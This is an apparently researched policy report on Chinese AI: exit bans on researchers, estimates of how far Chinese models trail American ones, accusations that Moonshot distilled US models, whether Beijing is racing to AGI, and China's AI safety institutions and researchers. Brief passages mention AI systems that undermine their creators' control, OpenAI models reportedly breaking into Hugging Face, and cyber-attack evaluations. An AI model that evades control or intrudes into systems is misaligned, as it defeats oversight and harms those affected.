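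A separate, public rule, the State Council's Order 841, took effect on 15 September 2026. It lets the commerce ministry and other central agencies stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if that person has broken export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the order sets no time limit on the bans and that the government has issued no detailed guidance. In some cases officials don't have to tell the person about the ban.

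The order applies to every industry. Prior writes that it specifically targets people in batteries, rare earths and AI, but lawyers who have analysed it disagree. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) says officials need a violation to use the order against someone, and can't do so merely because of the person's job or employer. The order therefore doesn't provide a basis for the approvals that Bloomberg describes, which apply to people who haven't been accused of anything.

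The National Immigration Administration says ordinary travellers have nothing to fear, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), and the CAC said much the same online. But Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told reporters that national security is now such a broad term that people could easily face bans without even the basic procedural protections in the rules, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026).

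The case of Manus shows why Beijing worries about AI founders moving their companies abroad. Two Chinese founders started the company in Beijing and moved its headquarters to Singapore, partly to avoid American limits on investment in China. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. Beijing blocked the deal, and the authorities reportedly barred the two founders from leaving China during the investigation. Founders who had hoped to copy Manus presumably concluded that they should leave China earlier or avoid returning for meetings.

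### What this does to the laboratories

Chinese developers can hire from a large domestic supply of trained researchers, many of them from state institutions. Of the 211 DeepSeek authors whose records Zegart and Johnston examined, 53 had at some point belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or one of its institutes, 21 to Peking University and 16 to Tsinghua. The Academy and Tsinghua also supply the PLA. Researchers evidently move between state laboratories and a private developer, or work for both, though the data don't show whether they take any military work with them.

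Senior people are much scarcer. American companies have offered some researchers tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, and Chinese firms short of computing power especially need engineers who can get more out of each chip. DeepSeek seems to have kept its core researchers. Hoover counted 31 people credited on all of the first five papers, and 31 credited on all seven. Anyone in the second group must also be in the first, so if Hoover used the same method both times, DeepSeek was still crediting all 31 in April 2026. Some may have left anyway, since a credited author may no longer work at the company.

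Travel limits could help a company keep such people but make it harder to recruit others. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says China has done very well at bringing talent home, but that these may now be "one way journeys" (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*). Someone like Yang Zhilin, choosing between a job in California and a start-up in Beijing, would have to consider that the move to Beijing might be permanent. Bloomberg suggests that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects limits on skilled workers to do more damage than China's tighter controls on capital.

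Travel restrictions won't stop scientific exchange, because companies such as DeepSeek can still publish papers and open-weight models. But researchers lose the conversations around a paper, where they learn which experiments failed, find collaborators and judge whom to trust. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had already told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, so American colleagues probably noticed this loss first. Bloomberg doesn't mention any safety researchers on the list. But if officials select people by their importance to the country, safety researchers at the leading companies could be on it, and much of their contact with foreign colleagues depends on meeting in person.

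## How close are Chinese models to the frontier, and is China racing to build AGI?

The best Chinese models are probably four to nine months behind the best American models on the market, and the gap seems to have grown since the summer of 2026. Some of the Chinese companies that make these models want to build AGI. The state supports these companies, but its plans mostly call for using AI widely. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the state was running an AGI project of its own.

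### The models in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came very close to the frontier in July 2026. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, second on the Vals index, and first on a test of web page coding. Moonshot itself said K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", and its own results support this. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01.

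The achievement is more impressive because Moonshot has so little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the company trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with 5.8×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored almost as high on Epoch's Capabilities Index (148 to 150). Epoch labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative. Moonshot also probably saved some compute by building its model later, when more of the useful techniques were public.

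In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3. It overtook Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). American companies soon widened their lead again. By late November, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models that ranked between Kimi and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

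| Developer | Recent model | Result | American comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, late November | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | six to seven months behind, by Epoch's estimate | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 36.8 on Humanity's Last Exam; 63.9 with tools | Claude Opus 5: 56.3; 63.6 with tools |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max Preview | no published scores | none |
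| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, October | none |

The DeepSeek scores come from the South Korean site OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* and appear to be the company's own. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, DeepSeek's model is far behind when it answers from memory but catches up when it can search the web and run code. Tencent admits in its documents that its new model still trails in research-level mathematics and long coding jobs.

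Alibaba's position is hard to judge. It claimed that a preview of Qwen3.8 Max was second only to Claude Fable 5, according to NDTV, but it released Qwen4-Max Preview in November without any scores. GLM-5.3 is impressive for its size. It beat Kimi K3 on many benchmarks with only about 750 billion parameters, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*.

Scores on the same index aren't always comparable. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gave the model 55 points and ranked it fourth of 215. A month later the model scored 47, apparently because Artificial Analysis had changed its tests. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, not 18. It may have used the older scores.

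### How to turn scores into months

The simplest way to calculate a lag is to find the earliest American model that was as good as the Chinese one and count the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 had 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, about the same as GPT-5.4, so *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of 3.4 months. But this method ignores how far ahead the leader is, and Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points by that month.

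In a similar comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind the world's best model between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch looked for the last date on which the world's best model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

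This rule favors the open models. Epoch says the lag would be six months if an open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was matched against. For example, Kimi K2.6 came out in April with 151.6 points, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, K2.6 was therefore more than six months behind on 28 May.

Open models were 8 points behind the frontier on average, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress.

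Epoch's four-month estimate is for how far open models lag behind closed ones, though the best open models were Chinese. When Epoch compared Chinese and US models directly, it found a longer lag, as the table shows.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
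| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five fields | about 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |

The third estimate comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two scores, and every 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out at almost the same time, scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

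### Why the answers differ

Chinese models do best on tests whose questions are public. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. When CAISI added tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, the lag rose to eight months. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On abstract puzzles that the testers keep mostly private, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it didn't choose them to make DeepSeek look bad.

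CAISI is part of a government competing with China, but researchers outside government found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models* sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open model reached each one. The lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. It was about the same when only Chinese open models were counted.

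The most likely explanation is that developers train their models on the public tests or on similar questions. Another possible explanation is that testers run the models badly. To keep private questions secret, many testers use other companies' servers instead of the developer's own service, and technical faults on those servers can make a Chinese model perform worse. Such errors probably don't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran the model itself and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

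The gap is also wider on long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. Both gaps were smaller than the six to ten months AISI had measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that these results didn't show whether open models could repeat the big jumps in cyber ability that American models made in April.

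Kimi K3 had not repeated them by July. It was the best open model at hacking but was still well behind the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

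For many users, price matters more than a few months' lag. One run of AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but a company with simple work to do may not need the better one. On the other hand, American developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models. *How far behind are open models*, by the WeirdML benchmark team, speculates that this makes the gap larger in real work than in any test.

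None of these estimates covers unreleased models. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. When OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, one of them was unreleased and stronger than any model OpenAI was selling. Chinese companies may also have better models in-house, though they have less computing power to train them.

Chinese state media make the gap look much smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%, the lowest on record. Such a percentage depends mostly on how hard the tests are. On easy tests, two models can score nearly the same even when one is much better.

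### Did Moonshot copy American models?

In late July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of covert, industrial-scale distillation, meaning training on the answers of American models. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform to do this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that sanctions were possible. Uren quotes both posts, but neither quotation includes evidence that outsiders can check.

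Anthropic said it had found almost 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected attempts to extract training data, and that Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai may have been involved. OpenAI made a similar claim about people connected to Moonshot. The Ukrainian site GSMinfo reported both claims in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have the full records, and they compete with the companies they accuse.

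Moonshot denied using distillation to improve Kimi K3 and attributed the improvement to changes in the model's architecture. The other Chinese companies denied the accusations or didn't comment. Reuters later examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, and concluded that Chinese models are trained on American models' answers. This is stronger evidence that distillation is common than that it explains K3's improvement.

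Two well-informed Americans doubt that distillation explains Chinese models' performance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". OpenAI would gain from the opposite conclusion, so his opinion deserves some weight. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that new training methods are making it less useful.

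Moonshot's later behaviour counts against its denial. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. A company that gained nothing from distillation would have no reason to look for new models to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might also explain K3's weakness in hacking. Presumably, American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves little to copy.

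It will be difficult to tell from the next models how much distillation matters, because the new defences against it coincide with American limits on rented chips, which took effect in November. According to GSMinfo, Z.ai may delay GLM-5.5 until at least early 2027, partly because of the defences. Moonshot expects a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses its foreign data centres, and Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027. According to Tom's Hardware, the two restrictions together could stretch the gap to nine months.

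### Three views of the race

Many people in Washington believe China's government is racing to build AGI, or worry that it would win if the United States slowed down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable.

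Others think the state mainly wants to spread today's AI through the economy and treats AGI as secondary. Matt Sheehan reads AI Plus roughly this way. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argues that Beijing rejects the idea of an arms race in which a lead of a few months is decisive. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) concludes that the two countries are "running very different races", with China promoting cheap, open models while American companies pursue AGI in private.

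A third possibility is that company founders want AGI and the state supports them for its own reasons, such as growth, prestige and independence from foreign technology. Alvin Graylin's description of DeepSeek comes close to this. The company is working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it thinks AGI requires them. It has no conventional business model, and its value depends partly on its status as a national champion and on expected state support.

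Official documents support the second view. The five-year plan mentions AGI in only one clause, and the AI Plus opinions hardly discuss frontier models. Xi's speech at the Shanghai AI conference in July was mainly about openness and sharing AI's benefits, but it is weaker evidence than the plans because he was addressing foreign governments he hopes to win over. The plans set out what officials should fund, and a national race to build AGI would be hard to run without instructing officials to fund it.

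The spending doesn't look like a state race either. Most of the money for large models comes from companies, which have far less to spend than their American rivals. Local governments offer start-ups office space, some computing power and access to officials. Graylin and colleagues report that the central government judges regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Helping to build AGI would improve a leader's record on innovation but might hurt it on jobs.

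The state owns part of DeepSeek, which is the best evidence here for the first view. But central and local governments want shares in many start-ups, so the stake could just be part of their usual industrial policy. Graylin found that companies planning to expand abroad often resist state ownership because it may make foreign customers distrust them.

If the state were trying to build AGI itself, the Shanghai AI Laboratory would be an obvious place to do it. The laboratory has government support and trains its own large models, including the InternLM family. Paul Triolo, another of Graylin's co-authors, describes it as a much broader institution that also works on AI for science and on ways to test other developers' models. None of its models is among the leaders in the rankings above.

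The companies' stated aims fit the third view best. Alibaba's chief executive has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, and DeepSeek is planning its research around AGI. Moonshot and Z.ai are harder to place, because their recent launches focused mostly on practical work. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promotes the model's progress in coding, 3D modelling and financial research, and Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 through a subscription for programmers. Alibaba also sells its newest model through a monthly subscription that includes office software.

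Chinese developers often mean something less dramatic by AGI than American developers do. Graylin found that they generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. By that definition, a company can work towards AGI and the government's goals at the same time, for example by building an agent that does a factory clerk's job well.

The second and third views can therefore both be right, one about the government and the other about some of the companies. The first has much less support but can't be ruled out, since a government could keep a small AGI programme secret. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American fears often come from mistaking China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down,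 and nobody had a clear answer.

### What would show a change

A state-led project to train a frontier model would be strong evidence that China is racing to build AGI. So would an order to merge the leading developers or to give one of them most of the country's best chips. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and chips are so scarce that other companies would probably notice if that many went elsewhere.

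By early December 2026 the Chinese market still looked crowded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers, against three in the United States. Osawa, in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three new entrants, all big companies from other parts of the tech industry, and compares them to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. Graylin saw far fewer models on display in Shanghai than the year before, but he describes this as consolidation in a market where text models earn little in China.

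China showed some signs of central control over chips, including the rationing of H200s. Triolo also expects the government to work with SMIC, Huawei and other chip designers on dividing up new factory capacity. A government racing to build AGI might do both, but so might one that wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers and share out a scarce supply.

Reuters and the Financial Times also reported in July that officials were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, but the heads of the AI companies told Graylin they had felt no pressure to close their models. Beijing could want such limits for security reasons alone, so they would be weaker evidence that China is racing to AGI than a change in who gets the chips.

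The H200 chips still in Hong Kong awaiting import approval are a better test of whether the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. If it let them in and sent most of them to one or two companies, it would be putting AI capability ahead of self-reliance in chips, and the evidence that it is racing would be much stronger.

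## Who works on AI safety in China, and who pays for it?

Most of China's AI safety researchers work at universities and state-backed laboratories, so most of their funding probably comes from the state. By mid-2026, researchers were publishing 50 to 60 safety papers a month, more than three times as many as in early 2024. Several of the best-known researchers also advise the government. The network that represents them abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), began without staff or a budget of its own.

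### Where they work

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a search of public sources, found similar work spread across several government-linked Chinese institutions. The table lists the main ones, along with the leading university groups and one independent organisation.

| Organisation | Status | Work on severe risks | Route to officials |
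|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests models; wrote a framework for managing severe risks | Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety |
| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Tests models; hosts meetings of Chinese and foreign researchers | Its government backers |
| Tsinghua University | Public university | Technical research, policy advice, international meetings | Xue Lan advises the State Council; Fu Ying was a vice foreign minister |
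| Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities | Public universities | Technical research | Professors who advise officials |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models; collects companies' safety commitments | The ministry it belongs to |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Safety institute for the city of Beijing | Tests models; builds security tools | Its director, Zeng Yi, sits on a national AI governance committee |
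| Concordia AI | Independent social enterprise | Tests models; tracks Chinese research and policy | Joint projects with CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory |

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's main job is to support the Chinese AI industry, and Elmgren and Guest noted in 2024 that safety wasn't its stated focus. It has since done a good deal more safety work. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with Concordia AI, and a technical report applying the framework to 18 models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai also describes the laboratory's work on mathematically checking code written by AI agents.

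BAAI has probably contributed most to safety by bringing people together. Its annual conference has included a safety forum with foreign speakers such as the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. They can still talk to BAAI, but some will avoid it as a precaution.

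Elmgren and Guest advised foreign safety institutes against working with another state laboratory, Peng Cheng Lab, because of its close military links. The lab's director, Gao Wen, has warned of severe AI accidents.

Much of the university research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University has studied how a weaker model can correct a stronger one. Researchers at Fudan have worked on making a trained model forget selected material, and a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong has studied the dangers of using AI agents in science.

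China has hardly any equivalent of the American non-profits that do much of the work on AI safety. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a two-week trip in July 2026, the host Nathan Labenz says that a few Americans with an unusual idea can persuade one rich donor to pay for it for ten years. Their Chinese counterparts, he says, are mostly professors, who have to build a career inside an institution.

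Concordia AI is the main exception. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, calls it a "Beijing based social enterprise" in *AI Policy in China* (2024). It produces much of what foreigners read about Chinese AI safety, and it depends on good relations with the people it writes about. Its figures may still be accurate, but few others publish figures to check them against.

Companies also pay for safety services. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes vendors who offer to handle the compulsory filing with the CAC and specialist firms that sell safety services. The government's list of approved companies has more than 6,000 entries. Because the filing rules create the demand, most of this money presumably goes toward meeting the CAC's requirements rather than addressing severe risks.

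The newest organisation is an AI safety hub that Tsinghua's College of AI launched in July 2026. At the launch, Labenz heard speakers name Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI as models for it. Both are shared workplaces where safety researchers from different organisations meet and train newcomers. The Tsinghua hub wants to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. China's new travel controls could complicate the trips abroad if the students go on to work for leading AI companies.

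### How many there are

The number of papers the community publishes is the best-documented measure of its size. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year, up from six a month in the seven months before that. Labenz says Concordia's database showed 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026, which he calls a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" a month in 2023. From Concordia's own figure of six, the rise is eightfold to tenfold, assuming Concordia has not changed what it counts.

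In the 2024 edition, Concordia counted papers and preprints on large general-purpose models or AI models for science if Chinese authors had contributed substantially to them. It sorted them into alignment, robustness (how well a model withstands attacks and unfamiliar inputs), testing for dangerous abilities, interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), and "systemic safety" (wider problems such as cyberattacks). Alignment was the most common subject, and interpretability was rare.

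Concordia's definition makes the count too low by excluding studies of smaller models, even those relevant to safety. But it also inflates the count by including work on deepfake detection and on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-written text. This work is useful but has little to do with biological weapons or loss of control. Many of the papers were also preprints, which nobody has to review before publication.

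Concordia used the same data to identify the main research groups. It looked at the last two or three names on each paper, where senior researchers usually appear, and called a group "key" if one of these people had at least three papers in about a year. Eleven groups qualified, including Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers were in the United States. Some of the work was therefore done for a foreign employer or outside China. Eight of the eleven groups had a senior safety author who was highly cited or had been nominated for a best-paper award at a major conference. These measures cover a researcher's whole career, so they may reflect work unrelated to safety.

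A count of papers can't be turned into a count of people. One doctoral student may write three safety papers and then leave the field, while an engineer who tests models at CAICT may publish nothing. Concordia announced in spring 2026 that it was adding seven people. Even if each of the 11 groups on its 2024 list had employed twenty researchers, which is only a guess, the total would have been 220.

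Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. China would already be level with them at the low end of that range, and several times behind at the high end. Paper counts don't measure quality or experience. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest, concluded in October 2025 that the Chinese field was far less mature than the American one in both technical research and policy.

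Safety research is also a small part of Chinese AI research. At the mid-2026 rate, Chinese researchers would publish 600 to 720 safety papers a year across all venues. NeurIPS alone accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, though only some were by Chinese researchers.

How much money goes to safety research is much harder to establish, because little of it is labeled as safety funding. The Shanghai laboratory funds safety research but mainly builds AI, so even its full budget wouldn't show how much it spends on safety. Professors use their groups' general funds and students for all their research, including safety. Chinese experts have discussed setting minimum funding for safety research, which suggests they consider current funding too low.

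### A safety institute without staff

CnAISDA grew out of a competition to become China's AI safety institute. After Britain and the United States created theirs, several speakers at BAAI's conference in June 2024 welcomed the idea of a Chinese one. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, two senior computer scientists at Tsinghua, publicly called for one in July, according to ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then put themselves forward, some with websites that already claimed the title. Other countries' institutes had formed an international network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) links CnAISDA's creation to the wish to join that network.

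The winner was a coalition called CnAISDA, which appeared in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which, like CAICT, belongs to the industry ministry but has done little on AI. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

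CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. The Chinese name also calls it a "network", which is more accurate than "association". According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, it had no secretariat or executive body.

Singer and colleagues put the UK institute's annual budget at £50 million (about $68 million) and its full-time staff at more than 100. The institute is part of the British government, tests companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities, and researches how to show that a system is safe. CnAISDA can speak for China at international meetings, hold events and advise the government, but it doesn't test models or set rules for companies. Some of its members test models, but they would do so even if CnAISDA didn't exist.

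The government's role in CnAISDA is still somewhat unclear. Fu Ying, its main public spokesperson, said it had government support. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who heads a research centre at the NDRC, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Neither statement shows which ministry, if any, gives CnAISDA instructions.

Singer and colleagues think CnAISDA is loosely structured because that spared the government from choosing a winner among rival institutions. Geopolitechs suggests it is because Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on safety and the government hadn't decided what it wanted. Both explanations fit the earlier competition among institutions. If the second is right, the government will probably give CnAISDA more to do once it decides what it wants.

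So far the government has given that work to other bodies. In October 2025 CnAISDA still had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website. CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark in February 2026, and TC260 created its working group on AI safety in March, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Zhou Bowen chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of his deputies. CnAISDA lists both among its leaders. The other deputies come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates information security. CnAISDA's leaders are therefore gaining influence at home, but through bodies that already had official powers.

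In June 2026 the Asia Society, an American non-profit, concluded in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* that neither China nor the United States had a structure that combined the ability to test models with authority over national security. An American official who wants to discuss a dangerous model with China still has to find several people.

### What the leading figures say

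Andrew Yao has given some of the starkest warnings. He is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has sent him a public letter of praise. At the Shanghai conference in 2024 he compared advanced AI to a new species much more powerful than humans, and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Matt Sheehan told China Media Project that Yao is among the computer scientists the government listens to most.

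In a lecture in December 2025, Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, said that the risk of AI helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had risen from low to medium. He also warned that networks of AI agents could set off unpredictable chains of failures. But he expects truly autonomous general AI to take another 15 to 20 years.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar, chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that in 2021 published ethical norms calling for AI to stay under human control. In 2024 he and Yao helped write an article in the journal *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

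Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. The same year he signed a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked this risk with pandemics and nuclear war.

Zhou Bowen is best known for his "45-degree law", which he presented in 2024. He wants a model's safety to improve at the same rate as its capability, so that progress follows a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Labenz says that Chinese models fall below the line, with safety lagging capability, and that people in the field there don't much dispute this. Officials can easily accept the slogan because it doesn't require anyone to slow down as long as safety keeps up. It is much harder to apply because there is no agreed unit for safety, so a developer can choose a scale that puts any model on the line.

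Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, may matter more to the leadership. He briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. Three months later he told the Shanghai conference that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that once it controls its own training it could develop beyond what people can predict or control. Concordia had not seen him speak publicly about such risks before.

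Fu Ying thinks openly released models have a safety advantage because outsiders can inspect them and find problems, although she accepts that they are easier to misuse. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, has warned that releasing increasingly powerful models this way could lead to catastrophe. Fu's argument suits China, whose companies lead in open-weight models, but many Western researchers make it too.

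Since October 2023, Chinese and Western scientists have drafted joint warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao is one of the main organisers, and BAAI co-hosted a meeting in Beijing. The statement from the first meeting, in Oxford, called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. The fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, produced the "Shanghai Consensus". It calls on developers to show that their most advanced systems are safe, governments to agree on verifiable limits to AI behaviour, and funders to support research into systems that are safe by design.

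Yao, Xue and Fu signed the Shanghai text, along with Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, scientists from the Shanghai laboratory, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun. It said that some existing systems already show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, whereas earlier statements had treated the danger as mostly in the future. The signatures show what these people will endorse in public, but a text that dozens of people must accept probably leaves out what they disagree about.

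### How common is this concern?

The people above aren't a representative sample. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, for example, profiles three scientists chosen partly because they were among the most vocal on safety. Such accounts don't show how many other Chinese AI researchers share these fears.

The doubts on record are mostly about urgency. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, CAICT accepts that general AI could escape human control but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely soon. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argue that open-weight models don't urgently need regulation now. They add that this could change quickly if the models' abilities jump, and they want a permanent centre to assess the risks.

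In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the two Chinese members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI. Both also come from outside the group that most often warns of catastrophe. Song Haitao works mainly on industrial uses of AI and on technical standards. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and has called for global cooperation on AI risks, but Concordia describes both men as focused on applying AI and helping countries develop it.

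Labenz asked a professor who had published a lot on AI safety whether his colleagues compared their "p(doom)", the chance they give that AI destroys humanity, over lunch. The professor said no and asked whether Americans really did that. He hadn't read *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of rapid AI progress and loss of control, and thought it was "too political". This is only one conversation, and he may have been guarded with a foreign visitor, but researchers can work on AI safety without predicting disaster.

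### What state money and politics allow

University presidents in China are generally Party officials, and Singer and colleagues say this keeps research in line with national goals. The same arrangement gives professors more access to policymakers than many foreign academics have. Researchers who want to keep their funding and access have good reason to present safety as part of developing AI well, as Zhou does with the 45-degree law.

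Researchers can now discuss loss of control fairly safely. Xi called for better safeguards against it in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, so a professor who warns about it is repeating what the leadership has said. Researchers can also criticise Chinese products. Concordia runs a public website, in Chinese and English, that compares the capability and safety of 47 models by name, and Labenz saw no sign that this had caused Concordia trouble. CAICT has been more careful, publishing its test results without naming the models.

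Because anquan includes political control, some of the testing does too. The Shanghai laboratory's FLAMES test checks whether models avoid harm and whether they respect Chinese values such as harmony. CAICT's tests cover "public order and morality". Even a published anquan budget therefore wouldn't show how much a laboratory spends on severe risks.

The clearest gap is the state's own use of AI. Concordia left autonomous weapons out of its 2024 survey, saying it wanted to focus on non-military risks. That choice is also common abroad and doesn't prove censorship. But it leaves writing about military AI largely to officers and defence engineers whose employers are buying it.

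## What have China's AI safety researchers found?

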